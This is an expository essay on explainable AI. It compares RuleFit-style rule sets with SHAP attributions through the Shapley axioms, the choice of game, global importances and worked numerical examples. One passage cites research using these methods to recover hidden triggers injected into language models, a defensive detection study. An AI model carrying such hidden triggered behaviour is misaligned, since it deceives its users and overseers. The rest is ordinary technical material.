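# Global rules and Shapley attributions in explainable AI: what each guarantees and whether they can be combined

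## Rules and attributions as two forms of explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. A trained model is a function that takes the values of several features, such as a loan applicant's age, income and debts, and returns an output, such as an estimated risk of default. A training algorithm picks a function that fits past examples well, but that function may be far too large for anyone to read. One way to explain it is with if-then rules, such as "if income is low and debt is high, then the risk is high". These are called symbolic explanations because they are written as explicit logical conditions. Another way is with an attribution, which assigns each feature a number for its share in the result. The best-known attributions are based on the Shapley value, a method from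 cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain among the members of a group.

### Why a trained model needs explaining

A deep neural network or an ensemble of a thousand decision trees is hard to understand, even though its owner can inspect every number in it, because the numbers are many and act together. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, list bail, medical care, loans and hiring among the decisions that such models now shape. They write that the computation is often too complex for the people it affects, the practitioners who deploy it and the regulators who must oversee it.

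In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment that followed, whoever controls such a decision must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data were used and how. Handing over the algorithm does not meet that duty. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

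In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to a model's predictions. They write that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one needs a simpler model to stand in for it. They call this simpler model the explanation model and define it as any interpretable approximation of the original.

### Local explanations, global explanations and surrogates

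The Austrian customer needed a local explanation, an account of one prediction. An auditor asking how the same scoring model treats applicants in general needs a global explanation, an account of how the model behaves over all its inputs. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) gives decision rules as an example of a global explanation. Analysts often want both. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, describe engineering work that uses a global analysis to find the dominant variables and then local attributions to examine particular failures.

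Both rules and attributions can serve as local or global explanations. A rule covers every input that meets its conditions and also explains each of those cases individually. An attribution initially explains a single prediction. To get a global explanation, analysts commonly average each feature's absolute SHAP values over many predictions. The result, called aggregate SHAP, is one importance score per feature for the whole model.

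A set of rules that explains a complex model is usually a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate the first. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) describes the idea: someone trains a readable model, for instance a small decision tree or a short list of rules, to mimic the predictions of the complex one. The target is the complex model's output, right or wrong, and the measure of success is fidelity, the closeness with which the surrogate reproduces that output. (Engineers use "surrogate" for something else, as Palar and colleagues warn: a fast emulator of an expensive simulation, which may itself be unreadable.)

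A surrogate is a separate model from the one it explains. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, observes that a surrogate which agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a user who cannot tell which explanations are wrong has little reason to trust any of them. Even when a surrogate closely matches the model's outputs, it may reach them from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can imitate the scores well by using race even if COMPAS never does. Because COMPAS is proprietary,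 she can claim only that this is entirely possible.

*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) draws the same distinction, using the terms external and internal fidelity. External fidelity is how closely the surrogate's predictions match the model's, and internal fidelity is how closely its way of reaching them matches the model's. Analysts commonly test internal fidelity by comparing the two models' feature-importance rankings, so they already use attributions to check rules.

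Rules can also be the model itself instead of a surrogate, in which case there is no other model they must be faithful to. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start. She cites a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes and predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS.

### Rules, rule sets and rule ensembles

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, give the standard formal definition of a rule. For an input x with features x₁ to xₙ, a rule is the product

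r(x) = I(x₁ ∈ s₁) · I(x₂ ∈ s₂) · … · I(xₙ ∈ sₙ)

Here sⱼ is the set of values that the rule allows for feature j, and I is an indicator, equal to 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only if every statement is true, so it works as a logical "and". For a feature with ordered values, such as age, the allowed set is an interval; for a feature such as marital status, it is a list of categories. If a rule allows every value of a feature, that feature's factor is always 1 and drops out. In one of their examples, three factors remain: age from 18 to under 34, marital status either single or living together unmarried, and a rented home. A person who meets all three conditions has higher odds of frequenting bars and night clubs.

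A rule set is a collection of such rules. In its plainest form every rule has the same conclusion, and the conclusion follows as soon as the conditions of at least one rule hold. A rule ensemble gives each rule a weight and adds the weights up:

F(x) = a₀ + a₁r₁(x) + a₂r₂(x) + … + aₘrₘ(x)

The constant a₀ is the output when no rule applies, and aₖ is the amount by which rule k raises or lowers the output for every input that meets its conditions. Several rules can apply to the same input, and their weights then add or cancel. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel, 2025) adds a linear term for each feature, so the model does not need many rules, each adding a small step, to approximate a steady trend. A rule with one condition, such as x₂ < 0.7, then captures a bend or a jump in the effect of a single feature. A rule with two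 conditions, such as x₁ > 0.5 and x₃ > 0.8, captures an interaction, which is the part of a joint effect that the features' separate effects do not account for.

The usual way to obtain a rule ensemble is RuleFit, Friedman and Popescu's algorithm, which collects candidate rules from decision trees and keeps a few of them using sparse regression. They designed it to predict outcomes from data, so the ensemble is itself the model. It can also produce a surrogate for another model if the analyst fits it to that model's outputs instead of the observed outcomes.

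### Attributions and the Shapley value

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats explanation as a broad category that includes rules, examples and counterfactuals, and reserves "attribution" for the narrower problem of splitting one prediction into contributions from the features. An attribution is a vector φ with one number φᵢ for each feature i. A positive φᵢ means that feature i moves the prediction up from a reference level, and a negative φᵢ means that it moves the prediction down. In an additive attribution, the reference level and the numbers sum to the prediction.

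Many vectors have the right sum, and the Shapley value is a principle for choosing one of them. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, as Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, records, to evaluate the prospects of each player in a game where players can form coalitions. In the application to models the players are features. The method needs a game, also called a value function: a function v that gives a worth v(S) to every set S of features, the empty set included. The Shapley value of feature i is then

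φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of features, and the sum Σ runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. |S| is the number of features in S, and ! means factorial (3! = 3 · 2 · 1 = 6, and 0! = 1). S ∪ {i} is S with i added, so the right-hand bracket is the marginal contribution of i, the change in worth when i is added to S.

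The fraction on the left is a weight. If the features arrive one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that the features arriving before i are exactly those in S, which happens in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of the n! possible orders. The Shapley value is therefore the average marginal contribution of i over all orders. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set containing one other feature, and 1/3 for the set containing both others. Each size of S has the same total weight, divided equally among the sets of that size. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

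The formula applies to any game, so everything specific to machine learning enters through v. Lundberg and Lee chose

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

where f is the model, x is the input whose prediction needs explaining, X is a random input from the data, and x_S is the part of x that belongs to the features in S. In words, v(S) is the model's expected output when the features in S have the values they have in x and the rest vary. With no feature fixed, v(∅) is the average output over all inputs, the base value. With every feature fixed, v is the prediction f(x). The choice solves a practical problem, since most models cannot return an output when some of their inputs are missing, and an average over the missing ones takes the place of that output. SHAP values are the Shapley values of this game. They inherit the four axioms that Popoola and Sheppard list under the names efficiency, symmetry,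 dummy and additivity.

A common alternative game draws the absent features from a reference distribution, regardless of the values of the present ones. Sarpong and Commey note that it agrees with the conditional expectation only when the features are independent.

### A model with two conditions

A small model illustrates both forms. Its two features are the conditions A and B, and it outputs 10 when both hold and 0 otherwise. Each condition is true half the time, independently of the other, so the two games just described are identical.

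The four combinations of A and B are equally likely and only one gives 10, so the base value v(∅) is 10/4 = 2.5. For the input where both conditions are true, if only A is known, the output is 10 half the time, so v({A}) = 5. Likewise v({B}) = 5, and v({A, B}) = 10. A contributes 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 if it is added first and 10 − 5 = 5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.75. B has the same value by symmetry, and 2.5 + 3.75 + 3.75 = 10, the prediction.

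When A is true and B is false, fixing A alone still gives an expected output of 5, but fixing B alone or fixing both gives 0. A adds 2.5 when it is fixed first and nothing when it is fixed second, an average of +1.25. B takes the expected output from 2.5 to 0 when it is fixed first and from 5 to 0 when it is fixed second, an average of −3.75. A's score is positive even though the output is 0 whether A is true or false when B is false, because the score comes entirely from the ordering in which A is fixed before B. When both conditions are false, whichever is fixed first removes the whole 2.5 and the other changes nothing, so each receives −1.25.

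| Input | v(∅) | v({A}) | v({B}) | v({A, B}) = output | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | +3.75 | +3.75 |
| A true, B false | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | +1.25 | −3.75 |
| A false, B true | 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −3.75 | +1.25 |
| A false, B false | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.25 |

The absolute SHAP values for A and B each average 2.5 over the four rows, so aggregate SHAP is 2.5 for each feature. This equals the base value only by a coincidence of these probabilities.

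*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses the same model with every number multiplied by eight. The conditions are fever and cough, and the output is the risk of a disease. The average risk is 20, a patient with both symptoms has a risk of 80, and SHAP gives each symptom 30 of the 60 extra points. Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people, recruited online, to divide the 60 points as they saw fit, and the most common answer was an equal split. This is some evidence that SHAP matches intuition when two features play identical roles, but it doesn't show whether people would find +1.25 and −3.75 intuitive.

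The rule for the two-condition model is "if A and B, then 10; otherwise 0." As a rule ensemble, it has a constant of 0 and a single rule of weight 10. It reproduces the output in all four rows of the table, and a reader can apply it to a new case without further calculation. It does not divide credit between A and B, and its form does not require it to.

Conversely, for the input where both conditions are true, the SHAP values divide the credit exactly and evenly but do not show that the conditions work only together. Read as an additive model, they give 2.5, plus 3.75 if A is known, plus 3.75 if B is known. When only A is known, the sum is 6.25, but the true expected output is 5. The sum is exact when neither or both features are known and wrong when only one is, because an additive model cannot represent the "and".

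### Guarantees on one side, logical form on the other

Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, describes a trade-off between SHAP and RuleFit while trying to recover hidden triggers in the behaviour of language models. He writes that SHAP gives attributions grounded in game theory but has no global symbolic form, while RuleFit gives readable rules but lacks SHAP's theoretical guarantees, so its rules may not reflect the importance of features across the whole model. Spadaccini and colleagues, who study risk factors for high cholesterol and blood pressure, similarly object that RuleFit's measures of feature effects are heuristic and can be inaccurate when features interact or when effects compensate for one another.

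The two papers propose unrelated remedies, both called RuleSHAP. Sovrano's RuleSHAP uses aggregate SHAP values to guide how rules are generated and selected. Bayesian RuleSHAP, the method of Spadaccini and colleagues, fits a Bayesian rule ensemble to data and computes its Shapley values exactly.

Sovrano's contrast is fair within limits, but rules and attributions lack different kinds of guarantee. The one-line rule above describes its model perfectly, and it breaks no axiom about credit because it assigns none. A comparison therefore depends on whether it concerns the guarantees that the axioms give SHAP or those that a rule set might have itself, such as fidelity. It also depends on what each guarantee covers. The axioms govern the division of v({A, B}) − v(∅), the difference between two expected outputs under a chosen game, whereas a rule is a claim about every input that meets its conditions.

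Combining rules and attributions may not preserve the guarantees of either. Suppose that a search procedure uses the aggregate scores of 2.5 and 2.5 as a hint to try A and B together, and returns "if A and B, then 10". The SHAP values behind those scores satisfy the axioms, but this does not mean that the rule has any of the same guarantees. Whether guarantees carry over may well be different for a method that starts with the rule and computes the SHAP values afterwards.

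## What the Shapley axioms guarantee, and about what

The Shapley value is provably the only division that satisfies a certain set of four axioms. People often argue that global SHAP importances therefore have a theoretical foundation, since the axioms are reasonable and the importances are built from SHAP values, which are Shapley values. Whether this follows depends on which game the theorem is applied to, and on what happens to the axioms when analysts average over many predictions.

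### Four axioms and one division

The axioms are conditions on a method that takes any game v and returns a share φᵢ for every feature i.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all features.
- Symmetry: if i and j add the same worth to every set that contains neither of them, their shares are equal.
- Dummy: if adding i never changes the worth of any set, its share is 0.
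- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

In the running model, A and B each have a SHAP value of 3.75 when both are true. Efficiency holds because 3.75 + 3.75 = 10 − 2.5, the prediction minus the base value. Symmetry holds because A and B have the same worth alone and the same SHAP value. If we add a third condition C that the model ignores and that is independent of A and B, fixing C never changes the expected output. C therefore gets 0, as the dummy axiom requires, and A and B each keep 3.75.

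We can check additivity by splitting the model into two. One outputs 10 whenever A holds, and the other outputs −10 when A holds and B does not, so their sum is the original model. In the first, A's share is 5 and B's is 0. In the second, A's share is −1.25 and B's is 3.75. Adding the shares gives 3.75 for each feature, the same as in the original model.

The proof that no other method satisfies all four axioms uses the fact that any game can be written in exactly one way as the constant v(∅) plus one piece for each non-empty set T of features. The piece for T adds an amount c_T to the worth of every set that contains all of T, and nothing to the worth of other sets. Features outside T make no difference to this piece, so the dummy axiom gives them 0. Features inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency together give each of them c_T divided by the number of features in T. Additivity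 then requires the method to sum these shares over all pieces, so the four axioms allow only one attribution for each feature.

In the running example, A alone adds 2.5, B alone adds 2.5, and having both adds a further 2.5. A's share is its own 2.5 plus half of the joint 2.5. The symmetry axiom requires this equal split, and no fact about the model's outputs could confirm or refute it. A method that always adds A first and B second gives A 2.5 and B 5, and satisfies the other three axioms.

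### Local accuracy, missingness and consistency

Lundberg and Lee state the guarantee for SHAP in terms of three other properties. Local accuracy, which is efficiency under another name, requires the base value and the attributions to sum to the prediction. Missingness, a technical condition, gives 0 to a feature that is absent from the input. It is weaker than the dummy axiom, which concerns features that are present but make no difference. Consistency requires that if a feature's marginal contribution is at least as large in a second model as in a first, whatever other features are present, its attribution in the second model must not be smaller.

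Consistency comes from Young's 1985 theorem, which characterises the Shapley value by efficiency, symmetry and a monotonicity condition of this kind. Lundberg and Lee claimed that symmetry is redundant in their setting. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give as a counterexample the method that adds the features in one fixed order, which gives A 2.5 and B 5 in the running example. Its shares have the right sum. It is also consistent, because a change that raises A's marginal contribution in every context cannot lower the one contribution that the method uses. Young's theorem applies once symmetry is restored to the list of axioms, so the error does not undermine SHAP values.

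### The same axioms in different games

The axioms determine how to divide the payoff of a given game, but not which game to use. Three games are in common use. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional game and use the marginal game to approximate it. The marginal game draws the absent features regardless of the values of the present ones. The baseline game replaces each absent feature with its value in one chosen reference input.

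Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very small case to separate the conditional and marginal games. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The feature x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input where both equal 1, with the baseline game added and its reference input set to zeros, the results are:

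| Game | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three rows satisfy all four axioms. The conditional row satisfies the dummy axiom even though it credits x₂, which the model never reads, because the axiom applies to the game rather than the model. In the conditional game, x₂ is not a dummy, since learning x₂ reveals x₁ and raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Janzing and colleagues point out that sensitivity holds for the set function, while users care about sensitivity for f.

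An auditor who computed conditional SHAP values for a recidivism model that ignores race could find credit assigned to race, because age and criminal history correlate with it. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression that they trained on data from 442 patients. Seven of its ten features had no effect on the output, yet all seven received non-zero conditional attributions, while the baseline game gave them 0. They also found that estimating the conditional game directly from the data is fragile. If every patient has a unique value on every feature, fixing any one feature at a patient's value leaves only that patient in the sample, so all ten features get identical shares. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this.

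Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal game is the right one because an explanation of a model should describe what happens when someone sets an input of the algorithm to a given value, which breaks that input's statistical ties to the others. However, the marginal game evaluates the model on combinations that may never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0 in the example. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) cites earlier work arguing that marginal values can mislead when features are highly correlated, which is the usual reason for choosing the conditional game. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown, so analysts must estimate it.

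A defender of SHAP can accept all of this. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, argues that no reference distribution is best in general and that each suits a different question. Treating the features as independent is usually appropriate for a question about the model alone, but not for one about the system in which the model sits, where changing one feature affects others. This is a good reply if whoever reports SHAP values also reports the game. The uniqueness theorem then justifies how the game's payoff is divided among the features, but the choice of game needs a separate argument.

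Some researchers also reject one of the axioms. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) describes the four axioms as often too restrictive for explaining models, and proposes a method that uses only orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁ in the copied-feature example, x₂ always comes first, and in the conditional game it receives the whole 0.5 even though the model never uses it.

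Even with independent features, where the conditional and marginal games coincide, SHAP values depend on the population as well as the model. Suppose B is true for 90 per cent of inputs instead of half, while A is still true for half. For the input where both hold, the worths are 4.5 with nothing known, 9 with A, 5 with B and 10 with both. A's share is now 4.75 and B's is 0.75, although the model and its one-line rule are unchanged. Sundararajan and Najmi count a similar case as a failure of symmetry, because the function treats its two inputs alike. Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable, because a value further from its average does more to explain why the output differs from its own average.

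### From single predictions to an average

The axioms also apply to one prediction at a time. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022), for example, states each of them for a model at a fixed point x₀. Measuring global importance requires a further step, and averaging the SHAP values over all inputs does not work. In the running example, A's four SHAP values average 0.

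In the conditional game, each feature's SHAP values always average to zero over all inputs. This is because the average of v(S) over all inputs equals the average output, whichever features S contains, so every marginal contribution averages to zero. The same holds in the marginal game when the features are independent.

This is why aggregate SHAP uses absolute values. In the running example, the two scores of 2.5 sum to 5, but they do not divide up any quantity. The output's average distance from its mean of 2.5 is only 3.75. The sum of the scores is larger because positive and negative contributions within a prediction no longer cancel once their signs are removed. When A is true and B is false, for example, the contributions of +1.25 and −3.75 add up to a change of −2.5, but their absolute values add up to 5.

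Additivity also fails. Feature A has aggregate importances of 5 and 2.5 in the two models that sum to the running model, but 2.5 in the running model. Part of the dummy axiom still holds, since a feature with a SHAP value of 0 on every input has an aggregate of 0. Two features that play identical roles in both the model and the data also still have equal importances.

Mean absolute SHAP also hides the direction of a feature's effect. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove that a feature can rank first by this measure and still have no overall upward or downward effect. Their example is a feature that enters the model through its square and is distributed symmetrically around zero, so it raises the output at both extremes. They propose reporting the SHAP ranking alongside the coefficients of a linear surrogate, with measures of the surrogate's fidelity and stability.

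The mean absolute SHAP value is still a reasonable statistic. It measures how far a feature moves a prediction from the base value on average, under the chosen game. But the uniqueness theorem does not cover it, so it has to be justified by its usefulness.

### When a small importance justifies dropping a feature

Scientists often use aggregate SHAP to decide which features they can ignore. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, showed that in the marginal game a feature's aggregate can be 0 even when the model's output depends on that feature. They constructed a model of two features, with data that lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is 0 at every point of the ring, although the model's output on the ring clearly depends on it. Marginal SHAP values also depend on the model's outputs at points off the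 ring, and they used a linear program to choose those outputs so that the contributions cancel.

They propose computing and averaging the values over the extended distribution, in which each feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of the others. On this larger set of inputs, a feature's SHAP value is 0 everywhere if and only if the output does not depend on the feature there. They also prove a version for small values. For a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, if the aggregate is at most ε, some function that ignores the feature has a mean squared error below d²ε. An analyst can approximate the extended distribution by shuffling each column of the data table separately before running the SHAP software. In the running example, A and B are already independent, so shuffling makes no difference.

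The bound is loose. A constant prediction of 0.5 already has a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so with ten features the theorem improves on this only when ε is below 0.0025. The error is also an average over the shuffled inputs, which may differ greatly from the real ones when features are strongly correlated. Bhattacharjee and colleagues aim to give the widespread use of SHAP for eliminating features a sound basis, but they do not recommend it as a first choice. They prove a guarantee for aggregate SHAP itself, though it is weaker than the axioms.

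### Global games that keep the axioms

One can also get global importances by defining a game about the whole model and dividing its value among the features, instead of computing Shapley values for each prediction and averaging them. These importances are themselves Shapley values, so all four axioms hold for them.

Shapley effects, which go back to work by Owen in 2014, divide the variance of the model's output among the features. The worth of S is the variance of the expected output given the features in S, which is the part of the output's variance that those features account for. In the running example, the output has a variance of 18.75. If only A is known, the expected output is 5 or 0 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 6.25. The same holds for B. A therefore contributes 6.25 if it comes first and 12.5 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 9.375. B's share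 is the same, and the two shares sum to 18.75.

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), introduced by Covert, Lundberg and Lee in 2020, divides a model's predictive performance among its features. As Jialai She (2025) describes it in *Beyond Additivity*, the trained model stays fixed, and the worth of a set of features reflects how much the model's expected loss grows when the other features are unavailable. The measure of performance can vary. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) use SAGE in a study of prognosis in 845 patients with colorectal cancer. They divide the C-index, which measures how well a model ranks patients by survival, among genes, disease state and other variables.

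If the running model predicts its outcome perfectly and the loss is squared error, SAGE gives the same 9.375 and 9.375 as Shapley effects. The two methods can differ when the model is wrong. Suppose the true outcome is 10 whenever A holds, regardless of B. The Shapley effects are unchanged, since they depend only on the model's outputs. The reduction in squared error from using both features is now only 6.25, and SAGE divides it into +15.625 for A and −9.375 for B. B's value is negative because the model relies on B and predicts less accurately as a result. Shapley effects are therefore suited to finding what drives the model's outputs, and SAGE to finding which features help it predict.

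Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, compared SAGE and Shapley effects with mean absolute SHAP on synthetic data with six known relevant features. They used ensembles of decision trees and 100 random resamplings of the data. With 100 cases of the rarer class per feature, all three methods almost never identified exactly the right six. With 200, SAGE and Shapley effects usually did, but mean absolute SHAP rarely did. The comparison with SHAP used only two artificial datasets, too few to establish a general ranking.

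Restoring the axioms still leaves the choice of game open. As She notes, SAGE uses conditional expectations in theory but marginal ones in practice because they are faster to compute. In the copied-feature example, Shapley effects split the variance of 0.25 equally between x₁ and x₂, while a marginal version of SAGE gives all of it to x₁.

### Fair division and questions about change

Attributions from complete and linear methods do not, in general, show how changing a feature would change the model's output, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score, although people often read them that way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. A method is complete if its attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over a reference distribution.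 It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary over an interval around its current value, and some of the reference distribution lies outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to continue any given behaviour near x in many piecewise linear ways elsewhere, a condition that moderately sized neural networks meet. Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the attributions cannot in general do better than random guessing at whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases, or whether it responds at all.

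In a model with a single feature, completeness fixes that feature's attribution at f(x) minus the average output. If the model's output is 10 at an applicant's income and 2.5 on average, the attribution of income is +7.5. The attribution is the same whether the output is rising, flat or falling at that income, because adjusting the model at distant incomes can keep the average at 2.5. Linearity extends this result to models with many features.

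The theorem does not apply to the running model, because its features take only two values. But when B is false, A scores +1.25 even though changing A has no effect, so a reader could still make the same mistake.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. They recommend defining the question first, then answering it directly by running the model many times on changed inputs.

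The theorem does not affect SHAP's own guarantee, which is that SHAP values correctly divide the difference between a prediction and an average, whether or not the output is rising at x. The theorem also does not apply to restricted classes of models, such as linear models, where most attribution methods identify the model's behaviour correctly. Nor does it cover the conditional game when features are dependent, because that game is then not linear in the required sense, as its credit to the unused copy x₂ in the earlier example shows. But an attribution that credits an unused feature is no better a guide to what would happen if the feature changed, so conditional SHAP does not avoid the problem. The problem is also not limited to contrived worst cases, since Bilodeau and colleagues report failures on average, both in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

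### Exact values and estimates

The Shapley formula requires the worth of every set of features, and each set needs its own expected output. There are about a million sets with 20 features and about a billion with 30. Watson states that exact computation is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast for every model.

The structure of some models makes Shapley values faster to compute. In a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature j is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. More generally, if a model is a sum of functions of single independent features, each feature's SHAP value is its function's value minus that function's average. For the maximum of M inputs, Lundberg and Lee give a method whose running time grows with M². Fast algorithms also exist for decision trees, although Sundararajan and Najmi found it unclear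 what distribution of the features the tree algorithm assumed. Lundberg told them that it was the distribution generated by the tree itself, so the algorithm also determines the game for which it computes Shapley values. Rule ensembles allow exact values too, under conditions discussed with the method that uses them. Treating a group of features as one player, as van de Wiel and colleagues do with the genes, also reduces computation because there are far fewer sets.

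For other models, analysts estimate the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, uses weighted regression to fit an additive model to the worths of the sets. The fitted model must be exact for the empty set and the full set. If the regression includes every set and uses the right weights, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In practice, the software uses a sample of sets. Lundberg and Lee report that Kernel SHAP needs fewer runs of the original model than simpler sampling does for similar accuracy. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues know of no result that bounds the distance between Kernel SHAP's output and the true SHAP values, so they prove their theorem for the output itself.

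Estimated Shapley values can break axioms that the exact values satisfy. Suppose an analyst draws 100 random orders for the running example and A comes first in 60 of them. The estimates are then 3.5 for A and 4 for B. They still sum to 7.5, because the contributions in each order do, but they violate symmetry, which requires equal values for A and B here. If the analyst draws separate orders for each feature, the sum can be wrong as well. These errors shrink as the number of orders grows. The standard error for A is 1.25 divided by the square root of the number of orders, or 0.125 with 100 orders.

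More sampling cannot remove error that comes from an approximation's design. Deep SHAP, a fast method for neural networks, applies the Shapley value layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the problem by analogy with a program that multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1, with a baseline of zeros. Applying the Shapley value at each step gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the program multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it starts with x₂ and x₃. The Shapley value of the whole function is 1/3 for each input.

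Aggregate SHAP has a further weakness when the individual values are noisy. Errors in signed SHAP values can cancel over many inputs, but an average of absolute values counts an error in either direction as importance. A feature whose true SHAP value is 0 on every input can therefore receive a positive score, which tends to be larger when the analyst uses fewer samples to estimate each value.

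## What a global rule set can guarantee

Sovrano's objection that RuleFit's rules lack SHAP's theoretical guarantees is correct about how credit is divided among features. RuleFit scores features, but no axiom constrains the scores, and two equivalent rule sets can score the same feature very differently. The objection does not hold for rules in general, because other rule methods have theorems about whether a fresh sample would yield the same rules, whether a better rule list exists, or how often a rule's conclusion is true when its conditions hold.

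### How RuleFit selects and ranks rules

RuleFit begins with several hundred small decision trees. A decision tree splits the data with a yes/no question about one feature, then splits each part with another question, and so on down to its end nodes, each with its own prediction. Friedman and Popescu grow the trees by a form of boosting, in which each new tree partly corrects the errors of the trees before it. Each tree uses only a random part of the data, which makes the trees differ. Tree size also varies at random. To capture an interaction among three features, a rule needs conditions on all three, and only larger trees yield such rules.

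Every node except the starting one then becomes a rule, whose conditions are the answers on the path to that node. A tree with t end nodes gives 2(t − 1) rules. In the running model, a tree might split on A and then, where A is true, on B. This tree has three end nodes, so it gives four rules: "A", "not A", "A and B", and "A and not B".

With 500 trees of six end nodes each, there are 5,000 candidate rules. RuleFit chooses among them with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights. It picks the constant a₀ and the weights a₁ to a_K that minimise

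prediction error + λ · (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_K|)

The number λ sets the penalty for each unit of weight. A rule gets a nonzero weight only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty its weight adds, so most weights end up at exactly 0. Friedman and Popescu choose λ by checking predictions on data that the fit did not use. *Tree Ensembles with Rule Structured Horseshoe Regularization* (Nalenz and Villani, 2018) replaces the LASSO penalty with a Bayesian prior that strongly shrinks the weights of unhelpful rules and barely shrinks those of useful ones.

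The penalty also shrinks the weights of the rules that remain. Suppose we fit the running model with mean squared error and λ = 0.375. The best fit uses only the rule "A and B", but gives it a weight of 9 instead of 10 and adds a constant of 0.25. It outputs 9.25 when both conditions hold and 0.25 otherwise, so it is slightly wrong for every input even though the exact rule was among the candidates. If λ is 3.75 or more, the best fit uses no rules and outputs 2.5 for every input.

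RuleFit then ranks the surviving rules by importance, which for rule k is

I_k = |a_k| · √( s_k (1 − s_k) )

Here s_k is the rule's support, the share of training cases that meet its conditions. The square root is the standard deviation of the rule's 0-or-1 value, so I_k measures how much the rule makes the output vary. A rule that almost always or almost never applies scores low unless its weight is large. The exact rule for the running model has a weight of 10 and a support of 0.25, so its importance is 10 · √(0.25 · 0.75), or about 4.33.

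Rule importance also has a local version, |a_k| · |r_k(x) − s_k|, for a single input x. Friedman and Popescu score a feature by dividing each rule's importance equally among the features in that rule, then adding up the feature's shares. When A and B are both true, the rule's local importance is 7.5 and each feature gets 3.75, the same as its SHAP value. When A is true and B is false, the rule's local importance is 2.5 and each feature gets 1.25. SHAP gives +1.25 for A and −3.75 for B on that input, so the two methods can disagree even in a model with one rule.

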